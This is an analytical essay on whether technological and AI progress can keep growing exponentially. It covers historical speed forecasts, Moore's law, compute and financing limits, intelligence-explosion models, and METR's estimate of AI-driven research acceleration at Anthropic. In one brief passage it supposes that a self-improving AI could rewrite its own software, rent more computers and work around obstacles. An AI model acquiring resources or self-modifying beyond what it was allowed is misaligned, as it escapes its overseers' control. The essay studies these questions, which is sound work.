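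Experts who didn't use the curve made less accurate forecasts. Shortly after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt predicted a crewed rocket in space by 1968 and a trip to the Moon around 2000. Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in 1961, and Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in 1969.

The story calls for some caution because Stine told it after the forecast had come true. The Technium exaggerates when it adds that none of the necessary technology existed in 1953. Rockets, the next engine in the trend, were already flying. An American two-stage rocket had reached about 8,300 km/h in 1949, and both superpowers were paying for long-range missiles.

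Stine then extended the curve further. It bent upward even on a logarithmic scale, as hyperbolic growth does, and implied that crewed vehicles would reach "near-infinite speeds by 1982". Stine worried that this might be too conservative. Similar curves implied that everyone born after 2000 would have an unlimited lifespan and that one person would have the energy output of the Sun at their disposal by 1981.

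Relativity rules out infinite speed, but the trend failed long before that mattered. A rocket's final speed is

v = u · ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with fuel and m₁ its mass without. The best chemical fuels give an exhaust speed of about 4.5 km/s. To reach 9 km/s, a rocket must start out 7.4 times as heavy as it ends up. For 18 km/s the ratio is 55, and for 45 km/s it is 22,000. Each equal gain in speed multiplies the mass again, so here the exponential works against the engineers.

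The crew of Apollo 10 set the human speed record of about 39,900 km/h in May 1969, and it still stands. OPB's *Artemis II astronauts return from moon with a splashdown* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Artemis II astronauts travelled farther from Earth than anyone before them. They came home at 39,692 km/h, which NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* puts at 130 mph, or about half a per cent, short of the record. The two speeds are so close because both capsules were falling back from the Moon, and a fall from that distance always ends at about 11 km/s. The science writer Adam Becker writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the best way anyone has found to make things go really fast is to drop them. The Parker Solar Probe, the fastest object people have made, reaches 690,000 km/h by falling towards the Sun, which is still only 0.064 per cent of the speed of light.

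Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, objected that the speed curve joined four or five separate histories. A horse, a steam train and a rocket have little in common, so the rise in speed from one to the next was no evidence that anything would follow the rocket.

### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

That objection also applies to Kurzweil's best-known argument. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, he accepts that every method of computing follows an S-curve. But he argues that as one method nears its limit, the pressure to find another draws in research money, and a new S-curve begins. Overall growth stays exponential, in his view, because the resources behind it are "relatively unbounded". His evidence is a graph of calculations per second per $1,000 across five technologies, from electromechanical machines to integrated circuits.

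Stine had noticed the same pattern in vehicles forty years earlier. Each kind levelled off at its practical limit, and then a new kind went faster. The sequence of horses, ships, trains, planes and rockets was about as long as Kurzweil's, but it ended within a decade. So five past successions are weak evidence of a sixth.

A defender could answer that vehicles are the wrong comparison. The Technium observes that nearly all lasting exponential improvements come from making things smaller, where energy matters less, and repeats Gordon Moore's joke that an aircraft that had improved like a chip would be the size of a shoebox. This is partly right, but clock speed also rose because components shrank, and it still stopped rising. The better defence is that Kurzweil's graph shows computation per dollar, which can keep rising through parallel chips when clock speed does not. That is reasonable if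 the measure is fixed in advance, but The Technium says that Moore's law, "redefined", will never end. If people can switch to a new measure whenever the old one flattens, no evidence could count against the claim.

Kurzweil also predicted that three-dimensional molecular computing would replace flat silicon chips. Becker notes that Kurzweil expected it to use carbon nanotubes and to take over around now, and that this has not happened so far.

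The table sets out what was in place when each of these trends reached its limit.

| Old method | Possible successor | Did it already work? | Was there enough demand? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum tubes | Transistors | Yes, in portable radios | Yes | Transistors took over |
| Propellers | Jets | Yes, from 1939 | Yes, from air forces at war | Jets took over |
| Jets | Rockets | Yes, in missiles | Yes, from Cold War governments | Rockets took over, but only for missiles and spaceflight |
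| Subsonic airliners | Concorde | Yes | No | Airliners stayed subsonic |
| The SR-71's engines | Scramjets | Only in brief tests | Very little | The 1976 record stands |
| Chemical rockets | Something much faster for crews | No | Very little | The 1969 record stands |
| Faster clocks | A faster kind of switch | No | Yes | Clock speed stalled |
| Faster clocks | Many cores and graphics processors | Yes | Yes | They took over work that can be divided |

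Successors took over only when engineers already had a working version and somebody was willing to pay for more. Transistors, Kurzweil's own example, had a market in radios before they replaced tubes in computers. Concorde worked but did not take over because it had too few customers. Clock speeds stalled despite demand. Buyers would have paid for a 10 GHz processor that ran cool, and chip companies had good reason to build one, but nobody had a working version.

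Demand can also disappear because something else meets the same need. The Space Review makes this point about spaceflight, where optical fibre and other cheap ground-based alternatives took over some of the work that people had expected to do from orbit. Physics and the market both allowed chips to keep improving for much longer.

When someone predicts that a new method will keep a trend going, readers can ask what the method is, whether it works yet and who is buying it. Stine could not have answered these questions about the vehicle that was supposed to reach near-infinite speed by 1982, and he admitted to having "no idea" how it would work.

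## Whether AI progress depends on Moore's law

After clock speeds stalled, computing kept improving in other ways. People who argue that AI will stall because Moore's law is ending assume that AI can't improve in other ways, or that those improvements would be too small to matter. Growth figures for AI can be used to test that assumption.

### Three factors that multiply

A developer who wants a more capable model can spend more money, buy chips that do more per dollar, or find methods that need less computation. The effects multiply:

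effective computation = spending × price-performance × algorithmic efficiency

Price-performance is how much computation a dollar of hardware buys. Effective computation is the amount of arithmetic needed to produce the same result with the algorithms of a fixed starting year. Of the factors that determine effective computation, Moore's law directly affects only price-performance.

In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training frontier language models was growing 3.5-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, after inflation. Multiplying the two growth factors gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, so its average growth rate depends on which years are included.

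OpenAI's growth shows a similar split. It tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. More efficient chips therefore multiplied its computing power by only about 1.3 a year, and the rest of the growth came from adding data centre capacity.

Algorithmic efficiency is harder to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* places models on a common scale and estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Earlier estimates were lower, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year.

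The table uses both estimates to show how long effective computation would take to grow a thousandfold if one or more factors stopped growing and the others continued at their recent pace.

| What changes | Yearly growth, algorithms at 6× | Years to 1,000× | Yearly growth, algorithms at 3× | Years to 1,000× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31× | 2.0 | 16× | 2.5 |
| Chips stop improving | 21× | 2.3 | 10.5× | 2.9 |
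| Spending stops growing | 8.9× | 3.2 | 4.5× | 4.6 |
| Both stop | 6× | 3.9 | 3× | 6.3 |

If hardware improvement stopped tomorrow, the thousandfold gain would arrive three to five months late. On a logarithmic scale, total growth would be 12 to 15 per cent slower. Even these figures overstate the role of Moore's law, because some of the improvement in AI chips came from shorter number formats and better design rather than smaller transistors.

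Hardware will matter more later, because spending cannot keep growing at its current rate. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that its compute spending grows fourfold a year. At that pace, Anthropic's annual compute spending would exceed world economic output in under six years. Once spending levels off, better chips would supply 18 to 27 per cent of the remaining growth. A sceptic could therefore reasonably say that the end of Moore's law will slow AI in the 2030s, but this is a much weaker claim than saying AI will stall.

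### Evidence that algorithms lead

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic also disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that some of these models advanced the frontier and that some used far fewer operations than 10²⁶. If *GATE*'s figure for Google's Gemini Ultra is right, most of the 2026 Claude models used less than twice as much computation as Gemini Ultra, a far weaker model from 2023.

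The disclosure also casts doubt on estimates of training compute. Epoch AI's trend implies that training compute has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. Starting from the 3×10²³ operations OpenAI used for GPT-3 that year, this gives about 3×10²⁷, at least thirty times the figure for most of the 2026 Claude models. Kaplan says public estimates of the compute behind Claude have typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate a model's training compute, they attribute too little of its performance to its algorithms.

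Other developers may have relied more on scale than Anthropic has, however. IT之家 reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its rivals, though he cannot see their data.

Falling prices support the same conclusion. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. It fell about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

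If chips improved by 49 per cent a year, a factor of about 8.7 in the 13-fold fall remains unexplained. Better algorithms account for only part of this. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of reaching a new level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A commenter on the article pointed out that AI companies make losses, so investors may be paying for some of the price cuts.

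*The Price of Progress* (2025) tries to separate these causes. It finds that the price of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year. It then uses open models to limit the effect of competition, removes the fall in hardware prices, and attributes the remaining gain of about threefold a year to algorithms. That is well below 8.7 but far more than the gain from hardware.

### Why the factors are linked

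The three factors affect one another, although the table treats them as independent. Many algorithmic improvements work better at larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with made-up numbers for a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. It might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 in one of 10²⁵. A developer who invented this design and then increased training compute would credit the whole fourfold gain to the algorithm, although most of it depended on the extra compute.

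Researchers also need computation to find better algorithms, because they have to test each idea by training models. Computation can therefore be essential to progress even when the final training runs are small. Kaplan gives algorithms most of the credit for recent gains but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This partly reconciles Kaplan's view with Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which says that "compute scaling is the key to AI progress".

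Chips and algorithms also develop together. Neural networks that suit graphics processors get more use and attention than those that don't. Training with 4-bit numbers needs both a chip that supports the format and a method that keeps rounding errors from ruining the model, so it isn't clear whether to credit the chip or the method.

A pessimistic calculation includes these links. Without better chips, training compute would grow 3.5-fold a year instead of 5.2-fold, which is 76 per cent of the old rate on a logarithmic scale. If algorithmic progress slowed in the same proportion, from sixfold a year to 3.9-fold, the thousandfold gain would take 2.6 years instead of 2.0. This delay of about eight months is more than twice as long as in the simple calculation, but progress would still be far from stalling.

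### Dettmers's case for a near limit

Tim Dettmers makes a more detailed version of the hardware argument in his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*. Dettmers is a computer scientist known for methods of running language models with low-precision numbers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.

The essay starts from "the physical reality of computation". Moving data costs more than arithmetic, and smaller transistors help much less with moving data.

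The problem can be severe for language models. To write one token, a chip has to read every number the model uses for that token from memory, and it performs only two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. NVIDIA's H100 can do about 590 8-bit operations in the time it takes to fetch one 8-bit number from its main memory. If it writes for one user at a time, its arithmetic units are idle more than 99 per cent of the time. Serving about 300 users at once would in principle keep them busy, since each number fetched would be used for all 300. But the chip also has to store and read a record of each user's conversation, which takes up memory and bandwidth.

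Dettmers argues that AI chips reached their best performance for their cost around 2018, and that later gains came from features designers can add only once, such as lower-precision arithmetic. Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, but few halvings remain.

Steady improvement in AI models takes exponentially more computation. Exponential improvement in chips offset much of the cost, but once it stops, spending has to grow exponentially instead. Dettmers concluded that one or perhaps two years of scaling remained.

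### Fu's reply

Dan Fu works on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, at Together AI, which sells AI computing. The company's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his reply to the claim that AI is close to a hardware limit. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often use only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could perform, and the share is often below 10 per cent when finished models answer users. Fu expects better software and 4-bit training to recover much of the unused capacity.

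Fu also argues that models lag behind hardware. The models available in late 2025 were trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had hardly begun to affect results.

Raising chip utilization from 20 per cent to 100 per cent would increase effective compute fivefold, though no real program reaches 100 per cent. Training compute has recently grown by that much each year, but chips improving by 49 per cent a year would take about four years to deliver the same gain. Better software could therefore make up for a complete halt in hardware progress for a few years, but it could not sustain fivefold annual growth for long.

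The idle capacity also results partly from the problem Dettmers describes, since arithmetic units often have to wait for data. Programmers can reduce the waiting by fetching data earlier or reusing it more, but they cannot eliminate it. Both sides describe gains that can happen only once, but they disagree about how large the remaining gains are and whether engineers will keep finding new ones.

### How both have fared in 2026

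The claim that chips peaked in 2018 does not fit the data. Besides the 49 per cent annual gain since 2023, individual chips have clearly improved. Epoch AI estimates a price of $12,000 for NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, and $25,000 for the H100, from 2022. The H100 is 3.2 times as fast at the same numerical precision, so a dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computation. Google's chips improved more. The TPU v6e gives about three times as much computation per dollar as the earlier v5e, based on Epoch AI's estimates of what the chips cost Google.

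Dettmers has a better case on moving data. The H100 reads its memory about 1.6 times as fast as the larger version of the A100, at roughly twice the price, so memory speed per dollar fell by about a fifth.

Newer systems get more work from each unit of computing power. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, 2026) estimates how much work AI agents could do on all the chips sold so far. This capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' total computing power grew only 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Epoch AI expects this growth to slow, so part of it may be another gain that engineers cannot repeat.

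Fu was right that much larger clusters were coming. The largest AI data centre had the capacity of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, and by November 2026 the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had the capacity of 1.5 million. Newer chips were also still coming. According to Epoch AI, NVIDIA had not recorded any sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

Dettmers's forecast of one or two more years of scaling cannot be fully judged until the second year ends in December 2027. The first year passed without a stall. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* as above the earlier trend for reasoning models. But if Kaplan is right about algorithms, that record does not prove that scaling kept working, so Dettmers could still be right about scaling even if he is wrong about AI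 progress.

Dettmers had also forecast that computing would reach physical limits within a couple of years. Some components have come close, since transistors now shrink slowly and number formats have few bits left to remove. But no physical limit had stopped the growth of AI computing by the end of 2026. The forecast resembles those of the lithographers, who correctly identified an obstacle to one part of the system and expected it to stop the whole system.

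Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes a similar forecast from 2025, that computation for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, could keep growing at its current pace for only one or two years. The reasoning was sound, because computation for one stage cannot keep growing much faster than the total. But the limit applied to the growth of a single input, and the best models kept improving through 2026.

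### Chip supply and electricity

Growth in AI computing has already slowed, for reasons unrelated to the laws of physics. Juniewicz and You (2026) find in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the Rubin chips arrive.

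Weak demand does not seem to be the cause. Sevilla (2026) estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

If training compute grows fivefold a year while chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the share of new chips used by the largest training runs about doubles each year. This can continue for a while because the leading AI companies do not use most of the world's AI computing. Eventually, training compute can grow only as fast as the chip supply. If it grew 2.5-fold a year, with algorithms still improving sixfold, effective computation would grow 15-fold a year instead of 31-fold. On a logarithmic scale that is 21 per cent slower, a bigger loss than the 12 per cent from ending hardware improvement altogether.

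Shrinking transistors further would not have removed the main shortages in AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI found that the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, rather than the supply of processors. Manufacturers can relieve such shortages by building more factories, sometimes quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Because the newer chips were also more powerful, the computing power it shipped doubled.

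Electricity supply is harder to expand. AI already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state uses, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Suppose the figure is 30 gigawatts, computing capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, and chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. Power demand then grows about 1.8-fold a year, and in about five years AI would use as much electricity as the United States does now, roughly 500 gigawatts on average. Power supplies rarely grow nearly that fast, so this growth probably has to slow around 2030, long before chips reach the efficiency limit for today's transistors.

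Single sites face the same problem sooner. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and $200 billion of hardware. The largest data centres in 2026 are approaching 1 gigawatt. The record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. However, in *Largest AI Data Center*, Cottier (2026) expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta's Hyperion should reach the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That would be 1.3 doublings in the fourteen months from November 2026, compared with two at the earlier pace. Developers can still link several sites for one training run, so the capacity of a single site does not firmly limit the size of a model.

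### Finance

A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, nine gigawatts would cost about $340 billion. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep building at the same pace.

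Investors' caution can slow the growth of computing even when they expect AI to pay off. Epoch AI argues that investors will prefer to scale up about tenfold at a time and check the returns after each step, rather than fund a thousandfold increase at once. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. If investors then took another year to judge the results, computing would grow tenfold every three years, or about 2.2-fold a year. Longer construction times would slow growth further.

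*Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Campbell Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's expansion that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But investors became more nervous in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) links to a report that the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, lost about $1.8 trillion on one especially bad day in early November. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) attributes the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

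A fall in share prices leaves existing chips running, but it makes raising money by selling shares more expensive and can make lenders more cautious, so companies may order fewer data centres. Because construction takes about two years, cuts made in late 2026 would mainly reduce the capacity that opens in 2028 and later.

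## When progress speeds up its own causes

AI can do a growing share of the research that produces ideas for better AI, whereas a falling object cannot strengthen the gravity pulling on it. AI developers still get their money, chips and electricity from outside.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that this feedback would "unquestionably" lead to an "intelligence explosion" once a machine surpassed every human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. Whether an explosion would follow depends on how much each improvement helps with the next.

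### A simple equation for the feedback

Let S be the level of AI software, measured by algorithmic efficiency. If S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Suppose that AI does all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed. The simplest equation is then

dS/dt = k · S^(1+a−b)

Here dS/dt is how fast S rises, and k sets the initial pace. The number a is how strongly better AI adds to research. If a is 1, twice as many AI researchers make progress twice as fast, but a is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The number b is how fast new ideas get harder to find. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research group Forethought, derives an equation of this form from a standard economic model of research.

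The proportional growth rate is k·S^(a−b), so whether growth speeds up depends only on the difference between a and b. The table covers ten doublings, which make the software 1,024 times as efficient.

| a − b | Tenth doubling, relative to the first | All ten, relative to the first | All ten, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 7.5 | 3.7 years |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 5 years |
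| −0.1 | 1.87 | 13.9 | 7 years |

In the top row each doubling takes 7 per cent less time than the last, and in the bottom row 7 per cent more. The first ten doublings take only about twice as long in the slow case as in the fast one. But when a − b is 0.1, infinitely many doublings take only 14.9 times as long as the first, so the formula reaches infinity after about seven and a half years, whereas when a − b is −0.1, growth keeps slowing forever. Measurements of AI ability are far too rough to distinguish reliably between two values so close together.

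### Adding a ceiling

Software cannot become infinitely efficient, so a more realistic equation includes a ceiling, K:

dS/dt = k · S^(1+a−b) · (1 − S/K)

Growth now speeds up, peaks and then slows as S approaches K. The next table shows the peak proportional growth rate as a multiple of the starting rate.

| Ceiling, relative to the starting level | Fastest growth if a − b = 0.1 | Fastest growth if a − b = 0.5 |
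|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 (growth only slows) | 1.4 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 12 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.8 | 385 |

If the ceiling is ten times the starting level, weak feedback never accelerates growth, even though a is larger than b. If it is a million times the starting level, strong feedback makes growth hundreds of times faster before growth stops. An intelligence explosion must therefore end somewhere, but it may end before anything dramatic happens or long after.

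Nobody knows how much AI software can improve. One rough comparison is with human learning, which takes about 10²⁴ operations over a lifetime, while training most of Anthropic's 2026 models takes up to 10²⁶. If nothing could learn more efficiently than a human brain, AI software might have less than a hundredfold improvement left. But there is no particular reason to think evolution found the most efficient way to learn.

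### Why growth cannot become infinite

Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten sees no theoretical basis for expecting growth to become literally infinite. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the second claim in a comment on the post. Human population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 per cent. Christiano agreed that such growth must eventually hit limits, but asked whether the economy might first grow by 10 or 100 per cent a year.

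Population also shows how misleading such a curve can be. Thorstad recalls in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a famous 1960 paper fitted a hyperbola to population and got an infinite population in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over eight billion, and growth has been slowing for decades. Faster-than-exponential growth does happen, as Christiano said, but Felten was right that nobody should believe the date on which the formula reaches infinity.

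*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives a more precise reason, based on the generation time, which is how long it takes to design, build and test each new system before it can help with the next. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of rounds of improvement fit into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Growth can then be faster than exponential, but it cannot become infinite in a finite time.

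*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes a case in which computer speeds double every 18 months and the researchers themselves run on those computers. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next 9, and the one after that 4.5, so speeds become infinite within 36 months. But the eleventh doubling would have to take about 13 hours, including the manufacture of the new chips. Yudkowsky does not take the curve literally, but he sees in it an important hint that research should go much faster when researchers can speed up their own thinking.

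The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the time between generations affects the speed of a chain reaction. Each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before. Because a few neutrons emerged late, the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky notes that if they had all emerged at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same growth per generation.

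*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a plausible path with four phases. Progress starts out exponential at the pace of human research. It then accelerates as AI shortens each round of research, settles into a much faster exponential when the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. Even without any lasting acceleration, research that ran ten times as fast would deliver a decade of progress every year.

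Some measurements could still go to infinity without anything strange happening. An AI system that never failed at the kind of task METR uses would have an infinite time horizon, but it might still be worse than people at other tasks.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

Thorstad, a philosopher, objects that an intelligence explosion requires extraordinary growth that its supporters have not justified. In a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. In the equation above, these times correspond to a − b of about 0.78.

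Thorstad expects growth to slow because good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also cites Moore's law, which took 18 times as many researchers to sustain in 2014 as in 1971. Replacing people with AI would not solve this, because the problems themselves are difficult, whoever works on them.

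This shows that b is above zero, but growth slows only if b is larger than a. For chips, b seems to have been much smaller than a. Research effort rose 18-fold while the number of transistors on a chip rose roughly three-million-fold, which gives a b of about 0.2 if a is 1. If the researchers had been programs whose number rose as fast as the number of transistors, a − b would have been about 0.8, close to the value behind Bostrom's dates. So the history of Moore's law is weaker evidence against self-reinforcing growth than Thorstad suggests. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would also have prevented human engineers from improving chips exponentially.

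The calculation leaves out factories, though, and Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is harder to answer. Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to processor cores, so if AI cannot speed up a tenth of the work, research as a whole can become at most ten times as fast. Better hardware needs mines, factories and power stations, and nobody can speed them all up by a factor of thousands overnight.

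Yudkowsky replies that an AI could begin with improvements that need no new factory, such as rewriting its own software or renting more computers. Unlike a pile of uranium, it would also look for ways around obstacles. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the fastest feedback loops change the least. An AI system can improve the software tools around a model in seconds, whereas a better pretraining method takes months and a successor to EUV lithography could take decades. If the underlying model stays the same, further improvements to the tools will probably stop helping fairly soon.

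### Problems that grow faster than computers

Another objection is that the difficulty of many problems grows faster than computing power. Ramez Naam, the critic of time-horizon forecasts, gave chemistry as an example. A dollar buys trillions of times more computation than in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard, because even the fastest methods need four times as much computation to simulate twice as many atoms.

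Naam applied the same rule to designing minds. If the difficulty grows with the square of the target intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. The successor would have about 70 per cent of the first AI's intelligence, so each generation would be less intelligent than the last.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern, answers that the AI could simply copy itself, which already gives 100 per cent. Gwern also challenges the wider argument at almost every step:

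- Proofs that a problem is hard usually concern exact answers in the worst case. Finding the shortest route through many cities is a standard example of a hard problem, yet a program found a route through 1,904,711 places that was within 0.05 per cent of the best possible.
- An AI that gets less from each extra unit of computation can still improve if it obtains more units.
- Small advantages add up. By their ratings, the chess program Komodo would score about 94 per cent against Magnus Carlsen at Carlsen's peak. Over a five-game match, this would become a 99.8 per cent chance of winning.

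These replies refute the claim that mathematics forbids an explosion, but they do not show that returns are high enough to cause one. Gwern concludes that using limits on computation to argue for a cap on what AI can do requires a much more detailed analysis.

In a second post on the CITP blog, Felten makes the objection more carefully. Exponential growth need not be explosive, since a savings account at 1 per cent interest grows exponentially. For over thirty years, the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line, even though computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially. Felten argues that if designing AI is like playing chess, machine intelligence would grow only slightly faster than linearly.

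However, chess ratings use a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so the same straight line describes exponential growth in the odds. The chess record can't settle how much improvements in AI add to research, because nobody knows whether ratings or odds are the right scale for research. Yudkowsky compares many such cases, including chess, chips, brains and economies, and concludes that we shouldn't expect one law of returns to cover them all, because they follow different curves.

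### How much AI speeds up AI research

Direct evidence was available by late 2026, after METR staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main measurement, from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, gave a factor of 1.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from all developers lowered the factor to 1.4.

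METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check this guess properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

A doubled pace does not prove that a is larger than b either. The equation assumes a fixed number of chips, but Anthropic has been buying more, and researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

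software progress ∝ labour^0.55 · compute^0.45

Labour includes the work of people and AI, and compute is the computation available for experiments. Doubling progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute is fixed, but only twice as much if compute also doubles. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to give its researchers more compute as AI made them more productive. Allowing for that reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. The formula also implies that a is at most 0.55 with compute fixed, so progress would speed up only if b were below 0.55.

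Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took the doubling as evidence against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, because extra labour had raised the pace without running into a shortage of compute. This evidence is weaker if Tadepalli is right that some of the doubling came from compute. Davidson still thinks a shortage of compute could slow research later, and calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives more weight to METR's finding that it had seen no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

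A change in training methods could also explain part of the faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration in several measures at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Developers train these models largely on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

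Research also requires judgement, and AI remains weaker at it. METR asked AI models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing a research direction is a similar task, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was good.

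Other parts of the work are slow however good the researcher is. An AI can write the code for an experiment in minutes, but then it has to wait while the chips run it. If experiments take half of a project's time and AI makes everything else instant, the project finishes only twice as fast. AI has also done little so far to shorten the two years it takes to build a large data centre.

Even so, the acceleration is large enough to matter for Anthropic's safety rules, which set a threshold for dramatic acceleration at twice the fastest sustained pace of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it, while the company told investors that it "may imminently" do so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes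 that Anthropic's models may plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra, who works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment, adds that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which depends on whether a is larger than b.

### Patel and Erdil

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

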